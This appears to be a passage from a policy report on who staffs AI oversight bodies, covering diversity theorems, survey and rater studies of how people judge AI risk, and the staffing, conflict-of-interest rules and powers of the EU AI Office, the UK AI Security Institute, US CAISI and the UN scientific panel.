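The solvers can also build on each other's work, so a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. Under these assumptions, there is a group size N₁ and a larger pool size N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better than the N₁ individually best solvers in a random pool of N.

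*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a reply by the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution, x*. In 10,000 throws, solver 1 will come up far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of solver 1. These copies get stuck in the same places, so the random group does better.

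Thompson objects that this has nothing to do with hiring, since an employer can't recruit fifty copies of one applicant. The result nearly restates its assumptions, which already include that the whole pool can always make progress and that the best solver sometimes can't. The theorem is also false as written. A solver can move between two solutions of equal value without improving anything, so the third assumption does not guarantee progress. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

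Hong and Page had already said that the best solvers are exact copies only in the simple, finite version, and that in a more general version they are merely similar. Their simulation doesn't depend on copies either. It places 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 on a circle, and each solver looks ahead by three fixed distances, moving whenever it finds a higher value. With distances of up to 20, the ten best solvers working as a group reached an average of 93.5, while a group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 96.1.

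Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, not diversity. Groups chosen to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random group. However, the score depends on the order of the distances, so solvers using (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they get stuck at the same points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the score measures diversity poorly than that diversity doesn't help.

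Thompson's own list of the ten best solvers supports the idea. Three of them used the same distances (6, 10 and 17) in a different order, and the whole group used only ten different distances. Ten random solvers would typically use about 16. A point that beats m random alternatives has an average value of 100(m + 1)/(m + 2), which is 91.7 for ten distances and 94.4 for 16. This simple calculation gives a gap of 2.7, almost the same as the simulation's 2.6, so the random group did better because it looked in more places.

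A more damaging problem is that the values are random, so the "best" solvers aren't experts in the usual sense. Doing well on one circle doesn't help a solver do well on another, whereas real expertise is useful on many similar problems. Later researchers who made the values less random confirmed the original result in its own setting but rejected many of the popular conclusions about experts. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also replicated the work in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

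### What the theorem means for a panel of experts

The theorem is a modest reason to avoid filling a panel with people who all use the same methods. If five specialists in one kind of safety test would miss the same fault, replacing one with a competent person who tests differently could help more than adding a slightly better specialist. This applies when testers search for ways to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, because they can usually recognise a success and build on it.

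The model fits a decision about whether a risk is acceptable much less well, because every solver in it agrees on V, the value of each solution. Members of an AI panel may disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a medical benefit, and more search methods won't settle that. The model also leaves out the problems that arise when people misunderstand one another, and it doesn't justify appointing people who can't make progress on the problem.

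Hong and Page say their paper is only about how people represent and solve problems, so its theorem is not about race or sex. Two engineers of different races who trained in the same laboratory might search for solutions in nearly the same way. Hong and Page think demographic background may influence how people approach problems, but they warn that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and less trust.

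### Why the effects appear only in some cases

The court studies suggest that a member changes colleagues' votes when their background bears on the case and the law leaves room for judgement. For example, Farhang and Wawro found that a Black judge did not change colleagues' votes in sex discrimination cases. Even a relevant background may not be enough, since Shahshahani and Liu found that Jewish judges were more favourable to religious liberty claims than other judges but did not influence their colleagues.

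On an AI committee, a member's demographic background should therefore matter most when it is relevant to the dispute, as it might be in one over a biased hiring tool. Professional background might matter in other disputes, such as whether a test of a model was sound, but the court studies don't cover that.

A committee that only advises should show fewer of these effects. Its members have less to bargain with, because the agency can ignore their advice even when they all agree. They can still bring new information and make colleagues prepare more carefully. Members may also feel less pressure to agree when their decision isn't binding, which would make it easier for a lone member to object. None of the court or jury studies tests this. The objection will also do little good if the committee sends the agency only its majority recommendation.

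## Do judgements of AI risk depend on who is judging?

A committee member can raise a new concern about an AI system only if they see a risk that the other members don't. Surveys find average differences between men and women, and between university and company employees, in how they judge AI risk. People from different countries also disagree about which chatbot answers are unsafe. But the groups a person belongs to are a poor guide to their judgements.

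### Men and women

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, who had spoken at AI conferences or written papers for them. Men were more optimistic about AI than women in both groups, and the gap was wider among the experts.

| Opinion | Expert men | Expert women | Men in the public | Women in the public |
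|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| Very worried that AI will weaken human connection | 35% | 45% | 52% | 63% |

Expertise made a bigger difference than sex. Expert women were less optimistic than expert men about AI's effect on the country, but more optimistic than men in the general public. A regulator that hired only women from these conferences would probably still be more optimistic about AI than the public.

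According to Pew Research Center, female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information, but about as worried about impersonation and lost jobs. In the general public, most gaps between men and women on specific harms were small.

These gaps are all unadjusted, so they could partly reflect where the women work. University experts were 11 percentage points more likely than company experts to want more control over AI in their own lives, and women were 13 points more likely than men. If women were 20 points more likely than men to work at universities, that would explain only about 2 of the 13 points (0.2 × 11). Field of research could explain more, because the conferences ranged from engineering to ethics. The survey reached too few Black and Hispanic experts to compare experts by race.

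Not every survey finds a gender gap. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked 139 students to rate the risks in six scenarios, such as biased decisions and autonomous weapons, and found that men's and women's ratings differed by only 0.06 standard deviations. But the sample was small, and the confidence interval includes the possibility that women were up to 0.39 standard deviations more worried.

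Part of the gender gap may come from how people feel about uncertainty. A PNAS Nexus study by Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and others found that attitudes to risk and exposure to AI help explain why women are more sceptical, according to Caltech. PsyPost reports that the 3,049 American and Canadian participants chose between a certain $1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of $2,000. They also read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that its workforce would benefit overall. Magistro told Northeastern University (2026) that the gender gap in support disappeared when women were certain about the effects on employment.

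If this is right, men and women can agree about what might go wrong and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. More women at a regulator would then affect its priorities and enforcement more than its detection of harms. But the experiment was only about jobs, so the same explanation may not apply to the expert women's greater worry about bias.

The gap also predates modern AI. In 1994 Flynn, Slovic and Mertz surveyed about 1,500 Americans on environmental and health hazards. White men saw less risk than white women and non-white people of either sex, a pattern that became known as the "white male effect". Much of it came from about 30 per cent of the white men, who tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities. One explanation is that white men have more control over hazardous industries and benefit more from them. Kahan and colleagues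 (2007) argued instead that people play down a risk when regulating it would threaten their social standing, and traced the effect mainly to white men with hierarchical and individualistic values. Others have suggested biology or upbringing, but biology does not easily explain why white men worry less than non-white men. A Swedish study found no significant gap between men and women, but more concern among people with a foreign background, which suggests that social position matters. If any of these social explanations is right, an agency that recruits by sex and race is using rough proxies for the social position, values or upbringing that shape how people judge risk.

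### Employers and disciplines

AI experts' trust in the industry varies with their employer. McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively.

Company staff may be more trusting because they have seen safety work that outsiders haven't, or because they depend on the company for their salary. People who distrust the industry may also avoid working in it. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it provides no evidence about former employees who have moved to a regulator.

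A larger survey found smaller differences in what people worry about most. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. Hype was the greatest worry for 7 per cent of company researchers and 4 per cent of the others, and jobs for 9 and 7 per cent respectively. Almost no company researchers and only 2 per cent of university researchers named environmental damage.

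In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as a worry (8 against 4 per cent). The gap is roughly four times its standard error, which is too large to dismiss as chance, even though the survey compared several pairs of groups across about 50 categories of worry and some of those differences would look significant by chance. The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the men and women, such as their fields, and only about 5 per cent of the people invited completed the survey.

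Judgements of AI risk may also depend on familiarity with AI safety concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, other academics and industry staff. It found two broad outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety concepts. Learning those concepts may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them.

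### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Some AI researchers focus on harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, and others on possible catastrophes, including human extinction. Surveys give very different impressions of how many researchers are in each group because their questions differ.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, fewer than named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) or misinformation (9 per cent). By contrast, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of something like human extinction at 5 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives the number of respondents as 2,778 and suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

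The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3 per cent figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They put 4 per cent of answers in a separate category for alignment and control, which covers the worry that AI won't do what people want. If few answers were in both categories, the two combined would rank fourth, just above jobs.

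The teams' backgrounds may have influenced what they asked. O'Donovan and colleagues work in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society affect each other. They note that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Each team chose a question that brought out the kind of concern its field emphasises.

Researchers' concerns about AI differed more by their beliefs about its future than by their sex. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. Among those who thought it was, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk and 2 per cent about hype, compared with 1 and 10 per cent among those who didn't. An expert panel could therefore be balanced by sex and race and still lean heavily to one side of this dispute.

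Many non-specialists are also concerned about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed in 2023, but about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The surveys took place at different times and recruited people differently, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that the two groups differ.

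More recent evidence suggests that the division between present and catastrophic harms is less clear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 risks over several rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts estimated a 12.8 per cent chance that false information, a familiar present harm, would cause a catastrophe within five years. Their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons, was 21.5 per cent.

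Even after this process, the experts had very different priorities. Each chose the three risks that concerned them most, so if they had picked at random, 12.5 per cent would have chosen any given risk. Only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Saeri and colleagues reported the answers in aggregate, so it is unclear whether lawyers and engineers, or men and women, chose differently.

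### People who rate AI answers

AI developers pay people to rate whether an AI system's answers are safe, and use the ratings to test and train the system. Rating answers is more like inspection than filling in a survey is, because raters judge particular cases. Researchers can also have many people rate the same case, which police forces and factory auditors almost never do.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight sets of ratings of text and images, some by AI and some by people. They started with the model

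H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here H_ij is rater i's score for item j, and β₀ is the average score. The term u_i is how strict the rater generally is, v_j is how harmful raters generally find the item, and ε_ij is everything else. The researchers then added the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and measured how much this reduced the unexplained variation in u_i.

These demographic traits explained an average of 5.25 per cent of the variation in strictness between people, leaving about 95 per cent unexplained. Still, 5 per cent is not trivial. It is the share that group membership would explain if two equally large groups differed in average strictness by about half a standard deviation. A random member of the stricter group would then be stricter than a random member of the other group about 63 per cent of the time.

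Culture had a similar effect. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into zones by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. The zones alone reduced the variation by 5.08 per cent on average. Adding them after demographics reduced it by a further 4.64 per cent, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight datasets. Raters' countries therefore provide information that their age, sex and ethnicity do not, although no dataset balanced all of these traits.

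Small average differences between groups of raters can still change the outcome for individual items. Eight raters from more secular countries all passed a hostile comment about the Roman Catholic Church, but all five raters from more religious countries marked it as offensive. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that in most of the datasets roughly 10 per cent of items would seem unsafe to exactly one of four broad cultural groups, and so would pass if no raters came from that group.

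Chance probably accounts for part of the 10 per cent. Saakyan and colleagues' method accepts groups of as few as three raters and flags an item if it is more likely than not that only one group's majority would find it unsafe. If everyone in two groups of three had a 50 per cent chance of calling an item unsafe, there would be no cultural difference between the groups, yet by my calculation the method would flag about 22 per cent of such items. Most of the actual items had more raters and were less evenly balanced, but the flagged share fell to about 3 per cent when Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70 per cent.

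 Saakyan and colleagues themselves call the result a rough estimate.

Older studies also found that the traits that matter vary with the task. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive online comments were. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters on a five-point scale, while men and women hardly differed. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) tried to predict individual ratings. Knowing a rater's demographics improved the predictions by 10 per cent, as did knowing their answers to a survey. Using both improved them by 22 per cent, so the survey added information that demographics did not provide.

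### People who look for failures

Red-teamers try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They have to think of what to test, so their backgrounds can affect the results more than raters' backgrounds can.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whose graduates often face prejudice in hiring and dating. The participants turned their own experiences of discrimination into tests of chatbots. Some found the work stressful and came away with negative thoughts about their group. All 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show that graduates of Seoul universities would have missed the same failures.

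*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of people from a targeted group with those of outsiders. Its 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group made half of the attempts and outsiders made the rest. Both also judged the results. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that using raters from the targeted group made the ratings more sensitive to harm. More sensitive ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but people who know a stereotype well are more likely to recognise a subtle version of it.

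The instructions seem to have had a large effect on what the red-teamers looked for, which suggests that managers can get many more tests for bias by asking for them. In one comparison, about 42 per cent of the STAR conversations concerned racism or gender and racial bias, against about 6 per cent in an earlier exercise by the AI company Anthropic. The exercises used different people and chatbots, but STAR had explicitly told many of its red-teamers to target particular races and genders.

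Researchers have studied professional background less, partly because there is so little variety to examine. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who study red-teaming, none of whom had worked on it with experts from outside computer science. Kim and colleagues cite an exercise in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. One would expect this when recognising a dangerous answer takes medical knowledge.

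### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit, is the best-known example of someone discovering an AI harm that affected her. Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified people by sex from photographs.

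"Gender Shades" tested three commercial products that classify gender from photographs of faces. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The products misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This gap was not visible in their overall error rates, which were between about 6 and 12 per cent.

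Buolamwini's experience plausibly led her to the question, but anyone with the same photographs and software would have got the same error rates. She also wasn't the first to compare groups. In 2012, Klare and colleagues reported that commercial face-recognition systems, which match photographs of the same person, were less accurate for women and for Black people.

One case also can't show how often personal experience leads to a discovery. This one became famous because the test found a problem, and nobody has counted the affected people who noticed nothing or the harms that outsiders found first. Many dark-skinned people must have had trouble with such software but couldn't audit it. Buolamwini also had technical training and a university post, so the case supports hiring people who have both the experience and the training.

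Once somebody has thought of a test, an agency can make it routine. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared the error rates of 189 face-recognition algorithms across demographic groups. The background of an agency's staff should matter more for finding unexpected failures than for repeating an established test.

### From a survey answer to a regulator's decision

Even if men and women do worry about different risks, the mix of men and women on a team may have only a small effect on whether anyone raises a particular risk. Suppose a regulator recruits ten people at random from the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. If all ten are men, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one will name bias as the greatest worry. With five men and five women, the chance is about 46 per cent. The regulator could raise the chance of checking for bias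 much further by requiring a test for it.

This calculation also assumes that the recruits resemble the people who answered the survey. A regulator attracts people who want to regulate, so the men and women it hires may be more alike than men and women in AI research generally. Officials must also work within the law and justify their decisions with evidence, while survey respondents can name any worry.

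Police research shows that opinion surveys can be a poor guide to which traits predict conduct. Party predicted Americans' views of the police better than race did, but in Chicago, Ba and colleagues found much larger differences in officers' conduct by race than by party.

Safety ratings are a better guide than surveys to whether judgements of risk depend on who is judging, because each rating is a judgement about a particular case. But a developer that combines ratings by majority vote can discard a minority's judgement. If two raters out of ten recognise a slur in an AI's answer and the other eight don't, the answer is labelled safe. Weidinger and colleagues instead asked raters to explain their scores and, when two raters strongly disagreed, gave both explanations to a third. Hiring people who see different risks could change what a regulator does only if the regulator had some similar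 way to hear a lone objection.

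## Who staffs AI oversight bodies now, and by what rules?

The new AI oversight bodies rely heavily on computer scientists and security specialists, some of whom used to work for the companies they now examine. The bodies' powers vary widely. The European Union's AI Office can fine developers, Britain's AI Security Institute can test only the models that developers agree to share, and the United Nations' expert panel can only publish reports.

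| Body | Size | Who appoints | Conflicts of interest | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, about 40 of them in the safety unit | European Commission | Officials must avoid matters in which they have a personal interest | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts | European Commission | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Advice and formal alerts |
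| EU Advisory Forum | 174 members | European Commission | Members may come from industry | Advice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | British government | Civil service rules | Tests by agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Budget of about $10 million | US Department of Commerce | Federal ethics law | Tests by agreement with developers |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | UN General Assembly | Members disclose conflicts | Reports |

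### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, Stan (2026) put the unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

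The total of 140 overstates the office's size as a regulator. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units in the office. Only the safety unit and the "Regulation and Compliance" unit are mainly about rules, while the other four cover subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. The office employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists.

On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. ABC News reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that the Commission can also interview a company's employees and cut off its access to the EU market, and that 38 more people were joining the office.

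The EU's Staff Regulations bar officials from handling a matter in which they have a personal interest, such as shares in the company concerned. The Commission must check candidates for conflicts of interest before hiring them. Officials must tell the Commission about any job they take within two years of leaving, and senior ones normally may not lobby their former colleagues for the first year.

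### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Their experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules on who may join the panel. The panel should include at least one and no more than three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. One seat for each of those 30 countries would fill half the panel. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Britons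 and Americans. The Commission must also seek gender balance as far as possible. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

Members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not cover earlier jobs, so someone could join the panel a month after leaving a developer. But members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The AI Office also has a legal duty to manage conflicts actively, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. When the Commission picks members for a particular task, it must consider possible conflicts, so it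 could keep a former employee away from the old firm's models. SEC accountants missed more errors when their reviews involved a former employer.

A lone expert on the panel would struggle to get a formal warning issued. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model only if a majority of members, 31 of the 60, agree. A request for information from a developer needs the support of a third of the members, or 20. The easiest formal step is a public hearing, which three members can ask the chair to arrange. If one expert in ten recognised a new danger, those six or so members could ask for a hearing, but they would have to persuade about 25 colleagues before the panel could issue an alert.

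People of different nationalities can also have similar professional backgrounds. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sit on the panel. Together they hold one in twelve of its seats, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the chair.

### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is larger and less specialised than the Scientific Panel. According to *AI Advisory Forum*, the European Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in business, universities and civil society. Members serve for two years and can renew once. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations. The Commission also aimed for a balance of genders and countries, but without the panel's numerical limits.

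Company employees can join the Forum because its purpose is to hear from interested parties. Its leadership balances them to some extent. In November 2026 members elected Catarina Nunes Santos, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, to represent commercial views, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, to represent non-commercial ones. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office then presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. The Forum cannot investigate companies.

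The Commission took almost nine months to appoint the Forum after applications closed in September 2025. In the spring of 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office in a letter that Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They said the office had not given them enough information despite several requests, while important decisions on the AI Act were already under way or complete. They also argued that without the Forum, influence depended on contacts in Brussels, which many groups working with the people most affected by AI do not have.

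The Commission announced the Forum's members on 1 June, within about two months of the letter. This met the letter's main demand, but the Forum could not advise on decisions the Commission had already made. One of the Forum's two chairs now comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which signed the letter.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By one count, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

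The leaders have similarly mixed backgrounds. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor. Jade Leung, who used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

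Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the rules for other jobs are stricter. The institute says some roles also need security vetting. The middle level of vetting usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level at least ten. The people who do the most secret work are therefore probably less international than the technical staff as a whole.

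The institute has no regulatory power and depends on developers' cooperation. How much they share is unclear. The Star reports that the institute's researchers are not told how developers train and create their top models, but the institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". A tester with years of experience at OpenAI might fill in some of what a company leaves out. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that people are now asking whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

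The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with much less money. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it tests models through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's funding this year is about $10 million, according to The Star. Britain's £66 million is worth about $88 million, nearly nine times as much.

CAISI's staff are subject to the same ethics law as other federal employees, which bars them from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. For a year after leaving a company, they must normally stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. At the SEC, the effect of an accountant's former employer lasted more than a year.

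### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advises governments worldwide through an annual report on the evidence about AI, but does not tell them what to do. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 after the Secretary-General nominated them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

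Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries on the panel. It looks less international when members are counted by where they live. Nine work in the United States and four in Britain, and the number from Africa falls from eight to three.

The better count depends on why a member's country matters. A Nigerian researcher in California may understand how people in Lagos use chatbots, but probably moves in the same professional circles as American colleagues. The panel is less varied by profession than by nationality. Most members are computer scientists or engineers, and Kherroubi Garcia lists two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine.

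### Standards committees and company boards

Much of the detail of the AI Act will come from JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the standards organisations with seats on the Forum. It writes standards for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. If the Commission formally adopts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. An inspector will then have less discretion, because the committee will already have decided what to measure and how.

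National standards bodies choose the experts. The committee usually doesn't pay them, so large companies can afford to send more people than charities can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. National bodies vote on the final standards, so industry's share of the members is not its share of the votes. But the experts draft the standards, so the national bodies can vote only on tests that the experts have included.

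Governments can also give the work to an existing body. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares the German agencies that could enforce the Act. The cybersecurity office knows the technology but may not cover every legal issue, the network regulator has a broad remit but could lack AI expertise, and the data protection authorities know privacy best. A government that picks one of these agencies also chooses, even if it never discusses it, which professions will staff its AI regulator.

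Some developers have safety committees on their own boards. OpenAI set up an independent one in 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay the release of a model. Such a committee can see confidential plans and act before the public is at risk. But the company's board chooses its members, so the people it oversees help decide who sits on it.

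### Pay and recruitment

The EU AI Office has struggled to fill its technical posts. In 2025 it was advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn over a million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office still had no head of its safety unit, and no lead scientific adviser nine months after applications for that post closed.

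Nationality further limits whom the Commission can hire. Its staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer reports pressure to keep a balance among the 27 member countries. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, doubted that a firm rule required this balance and thought it was more of an unspoken political wish. Many of the best European AI researchers have also moved to the United States or prefer to work in cities such as London or Paris.

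In November 2025 the office planned to hire another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. But almost a year later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of only about 40 people in the safety unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people, and told Politico that the office's enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

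Britain's institute can pay staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a job advertisement on IT Jobs Watch, listed a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the top grade, so the allowance was over half of the pay.

London and Brussels both pay far less than the AI companies, and the pay gap between the two narrows after tax. A £145,000 salary in London leaves about £89,000 ($119,000) after income tax and national insurance, before pension contributions. EU officials pay little tax, so someone near the top of the AI Office's range could take home almost as much. Britain's faster hiring and looser nationality rules may therefore explain more of its recruiting success than its salaries do.

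Low pay probably also affects who applies. People who take a large pay cut to work on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, or may expect the job to lead to a better one. At the SEC, the gap between agency and private-sector pay affected the agency's political makeup, but there are no similar data on AI regulators.

Older regulators have a more basic problem, which is a shortage of money. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that a lack of resources was the greatest obstacle to regulating the technology. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. Regulators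 told the committee that they mostly had the legal powers to deal with AI discrimination, but that much of their enforcement was reactive because they lacked capacity.

Agency heads have an interest in saying they need more money. Even so, a regulator that mainly reacts to complaints will depend more on who complains and less on what its own staff would choose to look for.

### Movement between government and AI companies

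People already move between AI companies and oversight bodies, and from one oversight body to another. Simon Möller came to the EU AI Office from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from Britain's institute. At least two people moved from the office to the institute in 2025. Many of the institute's researchers turned down pay packages worth millions to do what some of them call a "tour of duty" in government. The phrase suggests they expect to leave, and AI companies are obvious places for them to go.

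Von Knebel, in the policy brief *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, describes this as a dilemma without a clean solution. Regulators need people who understand the newest models, and nearly all of those people work for the companies that make them. But a regulator without its own experts has to trust what the companies tell it, which is also a form of capture. He therefore favours using outside experts while building up permanent staff. Evidence from other industries suggests that the main danger is an official handling a past or future employer's case, which is hard to avoid when only a handful of companies make the leading models. An agency of 40 specialists that kept former OpenAI and Google staff away from those companies' models might have few people left to examine them.

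Hogarth dealt with one conflict of interest by selling his shares in Anthropic after he joined the British institute. He told the New York Times it was an expensive decision, since the company is now worth far more. Selling shares removes a financial stake but doesn't affect friendships or professional loyalty.

In another British case, Matt Clifford resigned in September 2026 as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, over his new role at Anthropic. The agency does not oversee AI companies, but the case shows how hard it can be to manage two jobs at once. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reports that the safeguards lasted five days. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes a parliamentary committee chair as saying that "questions remain" about the conflict of interest.

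### Private auditors

Private auditors are about to do some of the AI oversight in the United States. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies will choose and pay the auditors. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

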